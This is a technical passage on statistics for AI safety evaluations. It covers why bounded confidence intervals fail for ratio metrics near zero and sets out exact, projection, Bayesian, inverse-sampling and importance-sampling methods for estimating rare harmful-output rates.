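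Continuous scores need a different proof, because their intervals may have no highest upper limit even if every interval is bounded. Gleser and Hwang (1987) gave one in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*. They proved that in a class of regression problems, including regressions with measurement error, no interval for the key parameters can have both positive confidence and finite expected length. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extends the result to discrete data and to a wider range of discontinuous functions. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (Moss, 2019) restates the original theorem in general terms and applies it to ratios of means.

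Applied to PGR, the argument has four premises:

1. Any PGR can occur with a gap as close to zero as we like. A PGR of 1,000 could be a gain of 0.1 over a gap of 0.0001, or a gain of 0.001 over a gap of 0.000001.
2. As the gain and the gap shrink together, the distribution of the measured scores approaches the one for three equally good models. That limit is the same whichever PGR we hold fixed on the way.
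3. The interval depends only on the data, and it contains the true PGR at least 95% of the time for every non-zero gap.
4. Any scores that could come from three equally good models could also come from models with a real gap.

If PGR stays at 1,000 while the gap shrinks, then by premise 3 the interval contains 1,000 at least 95% of the time, however small the gap gets. By premise 2, and under a mild technical condition on the interval, this must also be true when the three models are equally good. The same holds for a million or any other number. So when the models are equally good, the interval must be unbounded at least 95% of the time.

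By Premise 4, if unbounded intervals occur with positive probability when the true gap is zero, they must also occur with positive probability at every other gap, though that probability can be small. Fieller's set is unbounded in 95% of evaluations when the true gap is zero, and Dufour shows that no valid 95% method can have a lower rate in that case. The rate falls to 48% when the true gap is two standard errors and to 2% when it is four.

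If premises 1 and 2 hold, an interval that is always bounded must therefore violate premise 3. Lowering the confidence level doesn't avoid this. A method with a guaranteed coverage of only 1% would still have to return unbounded intervals at least 1% of the time when the models are equally good, so a method that always returns bounded intervals has a guaranteed coverage of zero. Excluding a gap of exactly zero doesn't change the result, because the argument uses only non-zero gaps that shrink towards zero.

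Dufour points out that corrected standard errors, more refined series approximations and bootstrapped critical values all fail for the same reason if they produce bounded intervals. Good behaviour in large samples does not prevent this failure. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, discuss bounded intervals for regressions with measurement error. The coverage of these intervals reaches the stated level as the sample grows, but at any fixed sample size, however large, their lowest coverage over all possible parameter values is zero.

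The argument does not apply to the harmonic mean of two directly measured rates, because that mean is continuous at (0, 0) and so does not satisfy premise 1. Putting the lower limits of the two rates' confidence intervals into the formula gives a lower limit for the harmonic mean, and putting in the upper limits gives an upper limit. The resulting interval is bounded, and it is valid at the 95% level if both rпate intervals contain their true rates simultaneously at least 95% of the time.

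### Three expected failures or forty

The impossibility result assumes that the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. Derumigny and colleagues (2019) find that the impossibility only partly disappears if the evaluator knows a lower limit for the denominator. At a given sample size, bounded intervals around the estimate can then be valid at some confidence levels, but not at levels too close to 100%.

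For a yes-or-no denominator, such as a baseline model's failures, let p now be the known lower limit on the baseline failure rate and α the permitted error level, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. No bounded interval around the estimated ratio can be valid if

$$\alpha < (1-p)^n.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of seeing no baseline failures when the true rate is p. The estimated ratio is then undefined, and Derumigny and colleagues treat the interval as undefined too and count it as missing the true ratio. At 95% confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so np, the expected number of baseline failures, must be at least about 3. With two expected failures, coverage can't exceed about 86%, whatever formula the evaluator uses when the denominator isn't zero.

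In the other direction, their method of construction gives a valid bounded interval if

$$\alpha > \frac{2(1-p)}{np}.$$

This condition comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which states that any quantity is more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². The proof requires the baseline count to differ from its mean by less than 100%, which keeps the denominator away from zero. The squared ratio of the count's standard deviation to its mean is at most (1 − p)/(np), so the inequality can guarantee this requirement with an error probability below α/2 only if (1 − p)/(np) is below α/2. The other half of α covers the error in the numerator. At 95% confidence, np must be at least about 40.

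If the baseline rate is known to be at least 0.001, these conditions require at least about 3,000 outputs, and about 40,000 are enough. The second figure uses the variance of a yes-or-no variable, which is small when the outcome is rare. The 2019 paper also has a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. That version would need about 2.2 million outputs because it ignores the small variance.

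Forty expected failures are enough for the construction to exist, but not for it to be useful. Suppose the evaluator knows that the baseline rate is at least p and the other model's rate is at most 20p, so the ratio must lie between 0 and 20. Adapting the construction to yes-or-no data gives these 95% intervals:

| Expected failures at the lowest baseline rate (np) | Interval around the estimated ratio |
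|---|---|
| 80 | ± 194 |
| 400 | ± 16 |
| 4,000 | ± 3.0 |

At 80 expected failures, the interval is far wider than the range the evaluator had assumed. By comparison, the delta method gives about ±2 when the true ratio is 20 and 400 baseline failures are expected. Much of the difference comes from using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is very conservative for failure counts.

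The theorems leave the range between 3 and 40 expected baseline failures unsettled. If the evaluator accepts even longer intervals, any number above 1 can replace the factor of 2 in the second condition, which lowers the 40 towards 20. For two failure rates, a valid bounded interval exists as soon as the first condition allows it. If the baseline count isn't zero, the estimated ratio is at most n and the true ratio is at most 1/p, so the estimate plus or minus the larger of n and 1/p always contains the true ratio. That interval is too wide to be useful, and the two bounds don't determine how narrow a valid interval can be with, say, 10 or 20 expected baseline failures.

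The earlier rule of thumb of about 40 observed failures comes from replacing p with the observed rate in the second condition. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the observed rate is an estimate rather than a known lower limit, so the support for the rule comes from simulations.

### What each way out costs

**A known lower limit on the baseline rate** removes premise 1. If fixed limits keep both failure rates away from 0 and 1, Kasy's results imply that the delta method is uniformly valid for large samples. With a small sample, an evaluator can still get a bounded, valid interval by using the assumed lower limit as the smallest possible denominator.

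The upper limit on the ratio then depends on the lower limit assumed for the baseline rate. If a model fails on 13 of 1,000 outputs and the baseline fails on none of 1,000, the first model's failure rate is at most about 2.2%, by an exact upper limit. The ratio is then at most about 220 if the baseline rate is at least 0.01%, but could be as high as 2,200 if the baseline rate is only assumed to be at least 0.001%. The data can't distinguish between baseline rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, because zero failures in 1,000 outputs is likely at either rate. An experimenter who assigns a known share of people to a treatment can justify a lower limit on that share, but a developer testing a very safe model has no similar basis for a lower limit on its failure rate, and usually hopes the rate is as low as possible.

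**A metric with a bounded range** may need an interval that covers the whole range. Dufour shows that near the point where such a metric becomes undefined, a valid 95% interval must span the metric's full range at least about 90% of the time. The figure is 90% because the interval may miss each end of the range up to 5% of the time.

For instance, if a sample contains no harmful outputs and no flags, any F1 score between 0 and 1 is compatible with the data, so a valid interval has to run from 0 to 1. This happened in 22% of evaluations in the harm-classifier example. An evaluator could also bound an unbounded metric by assumption. Relative risk reduction lies between 0 and 1 if a safety measure can never increase the failure rate, but an evaluator who assumes this can no longer discover that the measure does increase it.

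**An unbounded interval** keeps all the premises and gives up only the guarantee that both endpoints are finite. For a ratio of failure rates, the loss is mostly in the upper endpoint. If one model fails 13 times and the other never fails, the exact interval still starts at about 3. Such data can support a claim that the first model fails at least three times as often as the second, but can't put an upper limit on the ratio.

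An interval that allows infinite limits can still be invalid. The earlier convention of reporting zero to infinity whenever a count is zero can have less than 95% coverage. If the expected number of failures is 1,000 for one model and 0.13 for the baseline, the true ratio is about 7,700. The baseline has no failures in 88% of evaluations, and the interval then contains the true ratio. In nearly all the other evaluations, the interval is bounded and lies below the true ratio, so coverage is about 88%.

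An interval published only when it is bounded is again not always valid. Tsao (1998) proves that, under some conditions, the lowest coverage among the bounded intervals is zero, and confirms this for Fieller's sets. With a true gain of 0.1, a true gap of 0.0001 and a standard error of 0.02 for each score, about 5% of evaluations give a bounded Fieller set. Fewer than 1% of those sets contain the true PGR of 1,000.

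All these results also assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. An evaluator who instead keeps sampling until the baseline model has failed ten times avoids a zero denominator, but the number of outputs required has no upper limit. At a failure rate of 0.00001, the evaluator would need a million outputs on average.

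## Intervals and designs that keep their coverage

An evaluator can build a valid interval for a composite metric from valid intervals for its component rates. The naive interval does not work here because it has zero width when no failures are observed.

### Intervals for a single failure rate

The **Wilson interval**, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, uses the standard error that each candidate value of p would imply. It keeps every p that satisfies

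$$\left|\frac{K}{n} - p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, so the quadratic formula gives the limits. With no failures in 1,000 outputs, the interval runs from 0 to 0.38%.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which K or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which K or more would. Statisticians call it exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, and usually more.

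If none of n outputs fails, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, which gives about 3.7/n. An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side and solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since −log 0.05 is 2.996, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. For example, after 1,000 outputs with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

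Kim and colleagues use the exact method for models that never failed on a template of arithmetic problems. Their two-sided 99% interval for a million trials runs from 0 to 5.3 failures per million. However, they resampled those trials from stored outputs for about 100,000 inputs, and resampling can't reveal failures missing from those outputs. With one independent trial per input, the upper limit would be about ten times as high.

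For rare failures, the confidence limits depend almost entirely on the failure count. The table gives 95% intervals for the expected failure count, and dividing their limits by n gives intervals for the failure rate.

| Failures observed | Naive | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 2.1 to 11.7 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
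| 13 | 5.9 to 20.1 | 7.6 to 22.2 | 6.9 to 22.2 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they find too wide. That is reasonable for mid-range accuracies, but Wilson's lower limits are too high when failures are rare. If the expected number of failures is 0.17, any evaluation with a failure gives an interval entirely above the true rate. This happens in about 16% of evaluations, so coverage is 84%. The two methods have nearly the same upper limits, so a developer who wants to show that a failure rate is low loses almost nothing by using Clopper–Pearson.

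### Projection

Suppose a region R contains the true pair of failure rates (p₁, p₂) in at least 95% of evaluations. **Projection** applies g to every point in R and gives the range of the results. Whenever R contains the true pair, the range contains the true value of g, so the range has at least 95% coverage too.

This argument doesn't assume continuity, a slope or a large sample, so it works even for the 1% pass mark discussed earlier. With 13 failures in 1,000 outputs, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.69% to 2.2%. That range includes both passing and failing rates, so projection returns both verdicts, and the developer knows the data don't settle the question. Projection also works for the worst of several harm categories, where ties between categories break the delta method. With ten categories and a 99.5% interval for each, the interval for the worst category's rate runs from the highest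 of the ten lower limits to the highest of the ten upper limits.

The simplest confidence region for two rates is a rectangle made from a 97.5% interval for each. Each interval misses its true rate in at most 2.5% of evaluations, so both contain their true rates in at least 95%, even if both models answered the same prompts and their errors are correlated. For the ratio p₁/p₂, the lower limit is the lowest p₁ divided by the highest p₂, and the upper limit is the highest p₁ divided by the lowest p₂.

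A rectangular region gives a wider interval because its corners combine the worst cases for both rates, which are unlikely to occur together. For 100 failures in 1,000 against 200 in 1,000, projection gives an interval for the ratio of 0.35 to 0.72, which is 1.6 times as wide on the log scale as the delta method's 0.40 to 0.63. The extra width grows with the number of inputs. For an average of ten equally precise rates, the projected interval is about 4.5 times as wide as the usual one.

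For 13 failures in 1,000 against none in 1,000, the 97.5% intervals are roughly 0.63% to 2.4% and 0 to 0.44%. The ratio is therefore at least 1.4, with no upper limit because the second rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

### The exact interval for a ratio

A region shaped to suit the ratio does much better than a rectangle. It uses the fact, described earlier, that given the total of two independent Poisson counts, the first is binomial with probability ρ, the first model's share of all expected failures. Cousins and colleagues trace tests based on this fact back to 1940. The interval takes three steps:

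1. Treat the total number of failures as the number of trials and the first model's failures as successes, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for ρ.
2. Convert each limit to a ratio of expected counts, ρ/(1 − ρ). *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) gives this conversion and credits it to James and Roos.
3. If the sample sizes differ, multiply both limits by n₂/n₁ to get a ratio of rates.

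If the first model fails 13 times and the second never fails in samples of equal size, all 13 trials are successes. The lower limit for ρ solves $\rho^{13} = 0.025$, so ρ is at least 0.753 and the ratio is at least 0.753/0.247, or 3.0. The upper limit for ρ is 1, so the ratio has no upper limit. If the second model had failed once, the interval for the ratio would be 2.0 to about 550.

When the second model has no failures and the sample sizes are equal, the lower limit is close to K₁/3.7 − 0.5, so it exceeds 1 only if the first model has at least six failures. With 130 failures against 0 in 10,000 outputs each, the limit is 35. Testing only the safer model on more outputs also raises the limit. For example, 13 failures in 1,000 outputs against none in 10,000 gives a lower limit of 30. These limits don't require the evaluator to choose a constant, whereas an estimate based on a zero-count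 correction does.

Coverage is at least 95% for every possible total, and therefore overall, but it is often well above 95%. Cousins and colleagues recommend this interval to anyone who needs a strict guarantee, and otherwise suggest Lancaster's mid-P version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 13 against 0, mid-P raises the lower limit from 3.0 to 3.9. Mid-P's coverage is close to the stated level on average but can fall below it for particular rates.

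Gillibert and colleagues advise against estimating a ratio when either expected count is below 1. For larger expected counts, they recommend an interval based on the likelihood ratio, as long as neither observed count is zero. This interval is unreliable when a count is zero. With 13 failures against 0, for example, it starts at 6.3. If the true ratio were just below 6.3, all 13 failures would come from the first model about 15% of the time, and the interval would exclude the true ratio each time. But their advice against estimating a ratio is too strict if the evaluator needs only a lower limit, since "at least three times" is a valid and useful conclusion from these data.

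The exact interval requires separate samples and rare failures. If failures are common, inverting Fisher's exact test gives the corresponding interval for the odds ratio, where the odds are p/(1 − p). When the rates are small, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates. The exact interval is not valid if both models answered the same prompts, though the rectangle remains valid in that case.

For the difference between the two rates, projection gives finite limits of 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points for the same 1,000-output samples. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method combines the two Wilson intervals and gives 0.6 to 2.2 points. This interval is narrower because the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared errors instead of assuming that both errors are at their largest together, but its coverage is only approximate.

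### Bayesian intervals for 13 against 0

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown rate and updates it with the data to give a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, usually leaving 2.5% in each tail.

Two common priors are the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. For 13 failures against 0 in 1,000 outputs each, they give very different answers:

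| Method | Middle of the posterior | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | – | 1.4 to infinity |
| Exact conditional | – | 3.0 to infinity |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20 | 3.3 to 550 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 58 | 4.8 to 27,000 |

The lower limits roughly agree because they depend mainly on the 13 failures. The medians and upper limits depend on how much prior probability lies near a failure rate of zero for the second model, where the data provide very little information. The uniform prior's upper limit of 550 is the same as the exact upper limit for 13 failures against 1, so the prior has the same effect on this limit as an extra failure. The posterior mean is infinite under both priors. A program that estimates it by averaging random draws will still print a finite number, but that number tends to grow with more draws.

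By the impossibility argument, these bounded intervals can't have guaranteed coverage, but they can still do well over a range of realistic ratios. The table compares the uniform-prior interval with the exact one for three pairs of expected failure counts.

| Expected counts | True ratio | Coverage, exact | Coverage, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 10 and 0.5 | 20 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
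| 13 and 0.01 | 1,300 | 99.0% | Under 0.01% |

For moderate ratios, the Bayesian interval has reasonable coverage and a finite upper limit, which the exact interval often lacks. The Bayesian interval fails for the ratio of 1,300 because the uniform prior assigns a probability of only 1 in 100,000 to failure rates below 0.001%.

A prior based on real evidence is easier to defend. If the evaluator judges that evidence from earlier versions of the safer model should count as much as observing one failure in 2,000 outputs, adding this to the uniform prior changes the interval to about 6 to 180. The upper limit then depends on the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones, but readers can see that assumption and dispute it.

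### Simulations that draw rates from the prior

Bowyer and colleagues make the most prominent case for Bayesian intervals in language-model evaluation. They drew 100 true accuracies and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each sample size (3, 10, 30 and 100). At n = 100, naive 95% intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size.

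The Bayesian intervals were guaranteed to have the right coverage because the simulation drew each true accuracy from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. Given the data, the true accuracy is then a random draw from the posterior, so a 95% credible interval contains it 95% of the time. The comparison shows that the naive and bootstrap intervals have too little coverage, but it can't show how the Bayesian method performs when the prior is wrong.

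An appendix tests that case by drawing the true accuracies from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, or fixing them at 50%, 80% or 95%, while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. With the mismatched distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly as n grew. This is reassuring for ordinary benchmarks. However, the lowest fixed failure rate in these single-model tests was 5%, which is far above the rates that matter in many safety evaluations.

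Below that range, the equal-tailed interval in the paper's sample code can have zero coverage. With no failures in 1,000 outputs, it runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%. If the true failure rate is 0.002%, the interval misses it in every evaluation, including the 98% with no failures. A highest-posterior-density interval avoids this because it starts at zero when there are no failures. It ends at about 0.3%, almost the same as the upper limit from the rule of three. This type of interval was also tried in the paper for other purposes.

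For two models, they compared intervals for the odds ratio. The Bayesian intervals again matched their stated coverage, for the same reason, while intervals from Fisher's exact test were conservative. Their comparison of widths excluded infinitely wide Fisher intervals, which made up 43.5% of cases at n = 3 and 1.9% at n = 100. Zero counts are uncommon in larger samples when accuracies are drawn uniformly, but with an expected failure count of 1 they would occur 37% of the time at any sample size. Leaving them out would then hide the cases where the data give no upper limit.

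The paper also says that the central limit theorem can't provide an interval for an odds ratio, because the odds ratio is not an average. The theorem alone can't, but the delta method extends it to smooth functions, as the paper's own appendix explains for F1. The log of the odds ratio has an estimated standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_1} + \frac{1}{n_1-K_1} + \frac{1}{K_2} + \frac{1}{n_2-K_2}}.$$

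Comparing 100 failures in 1,000 with 200 in 1,000 gives an odds ratio of 0.44, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.58. The formula fails when a count is zero, because of small counts rather than non-linearity.

For F1, the simulation drew the shares of true positives, false positives, misses and correctly ignored outputs from a uniform distribution over all possible combinations. The Bayesian interval used that distribution as its prior, and its coverage stayed close to the stated level, while the bootstrap's coverage fell below it. On average, half of the simulated outputs were positive, far more than when harm is rare. Still, in the earlier example of a harm classifier with 1.5 expected relevant outputs and a true F1 of 0.70, the Bayesian interval has about 98% coverage, compared with at most 28% for the naive interval. When the sample contains no relevant outputs, the Bayesian interval runs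 from 0.02 to 0.91, a range that comes entirely from the prior. The interval can never contain 1, so its coverage is zero for a detector that makes no errors.

### Sampling until enough failures occur

No interval can make up for a lack of observed failures. One way to obtain failures is to keep sampling until the model has failed r times and record N, the number of outputs this took. J. B. S. Haldane described this method, now called **inverse sampling**, in 1945.

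The obvious estimate, r/N, is slightly too high on average, because the last output is always a failure. Haldane's estimate, (r − 1)/(N − 1), is unbiased. When failures are rare, its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{r-2}$ regardless of the failure rate, or 35% at r = 10.

If an evaluator samples both models until each has failed r times, the ratio of their failure rates has a natural estimate of N₂/N₁. For rare failures, the relative error of this estimate has a known distribution that doesn't depend on either rate. A 95% interval therefore runs from the estimate divided by a fixed factor to the estimate multiplied by it:

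| Failures per model | Factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 1.6 |

This interval is bounded and has the right coverage even when the denominator rate is tiny. This is possible only because the number of outputs has no upper limit.

An evaluator can also set a maximum number of outputs in advance. If the model reaches r failures before this cap, the evaluator can still use the exact inverse-sampling limits for its failure rate. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the Clopper–Pearson limits for the failures observed. The combined procedure still has at least 95% coverage because the possible results remain ordered from safest to most harmful. However, with a cap, a ratio may again have no upper limit.

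### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator draws outputs x from a proposal distribution q, under which harm is more likely, and weights each harmful output by how much less likely it is under the original model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every harmful output that the model can.

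Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01% and the proposal makes every harmful output 2,000 times more likely, so that 20% of its outputs are harmful. With 500 outputs, the estimate's relative standard error is 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to match it.

Real proposals raise the probability of some harmful outputs more than others, so the weights vary and the proposals save fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts for five small open models. They built their proposals by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards unsafe answers. Direct sampling had already shown that a single answer to each prompt can be misleading, since Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when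 it always chose its most likely next word, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities around 0.01% with 500 samples. But at that rate, 10,000 direct samples would contain only one failure on average, so the comparison is a weak check in the rarest cases.

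The main risk to coverage is a kind of failure that the proposal rarely produces. If such a kind made up half of the harmful probability in the example above, 500 outputs would probably include no examples of it. The estimate would be about 0.005% with a relative standard error of about 13%, and the interval would exclude the true 0.01%. The method would remain unbiased only because a rare run would hit the missing kind and give a huge overestimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) builds its proposal by altering the model's weights, and that proposal must also produce failures often and cover all the ways to fail.

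Kim and colleagues limit this risk by drawing at least 10% of their inputs from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 10. If importance sampling with 10% of inputs drawn this way finds no failures in n outputs, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is 30/n, ten times the 3/n that the rule of three gives for direct sampling.

Their savings ranged from 0.95 times, a slight loss, to 156 times. The largest came from one template on which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures were highly concentrated, and no other combination of model and template exceeded about 17 times. Three features of the calculation make the savings look better than an evaluator should expect. The authors excluded combinations with no observed failures. They counted savings only for settings where at least 98 of 100 intervals, with a stated coverage of 99%, contained the true rate. They could also tell which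 settings worked because they knew the true rate from a billion resampled trials, which an evaluator facing a new model would not have.

#### Splitting promising outputs

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs in parallel from the original model, without a proposal distribution. They pause at fixed points to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy texts in promising groups, drop some from crowded groups, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, but it is precise only if the grouping is good.

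On their main prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation with probability 0.00124%. With 14,336 samples, the best grouping was equivalent to direct sampling with 2.16 times as many samples, and random grouping to direct sampling with only 0.18 times as many. The best version returned an estimate of exactly zero in 2.9% of runs, compared with 10.9% for the method of Angell and colleagues, whose estimates also varied more than those from direct sampling would have. These results come from a rival group's test on one prompt with a few dozen runs, but they show that savings measured on one task may not carry over to another.

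Dividing the true rate by the standard error and squaring the quotient gives an equivalent expected failure count for any of these results. The best version here has a count of (1.24/2.00)², or about 0.4, and direct sampling has 0.18, both too low for a ratio. Kim and colleagues' relative standard errors of about 1% correspond to 10,000 expected failures, which is ample if the proposal distribution covers all the failures.

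Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. When they lowered the toxicity threshold so that more outputs counted as toxic, and re-used the old samples, the two proposal-based methods had errors of about 60%, while theirs had errors of 1% to 14%. The proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of harm.

### Scores that stay finite at zero

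Estimates of rare probabilities also need a fair way to compare them with the truth. Ratios and logarithms are infinite for an estimate of zero, while squared error is finite but ignores large relative errors in tiny probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for an estimate p of a true probability q:

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

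The score is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster has no reason to deliberately raise or lower an estimate. The small constant ε keeps the score finite at p = 0. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates, and values above 1.5 penalise underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu multiply the score by $q^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging so that equal relative errors count about equally for rare and common events.

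If ε is one thousandth of the true probability, the weighted scores are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 59 | 993 |

The penalty for estimating zero depends on ε, much as a corrected ratio depends on the constant added to its counts. With α = 2, making ε ten times smaller makes the penalty about ten times larger. Because ε is the same for all events in a test, the penalty is also about 10,000 times larger for an event with probability 10⁻⁵ than for one with probability 10⁻⁹, so a few zeros can dominate the average.

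The choice of α can change which estimation method ranks best. Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating how often small language models would output particular rare words. At α = 1.5, their own method had lower loss than the strongest alternative on two of three models, and the two methods nearly tied on the third. At α = 2, the alternative did better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator should therefore fix α and ε before seeing any estimates, based on how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.
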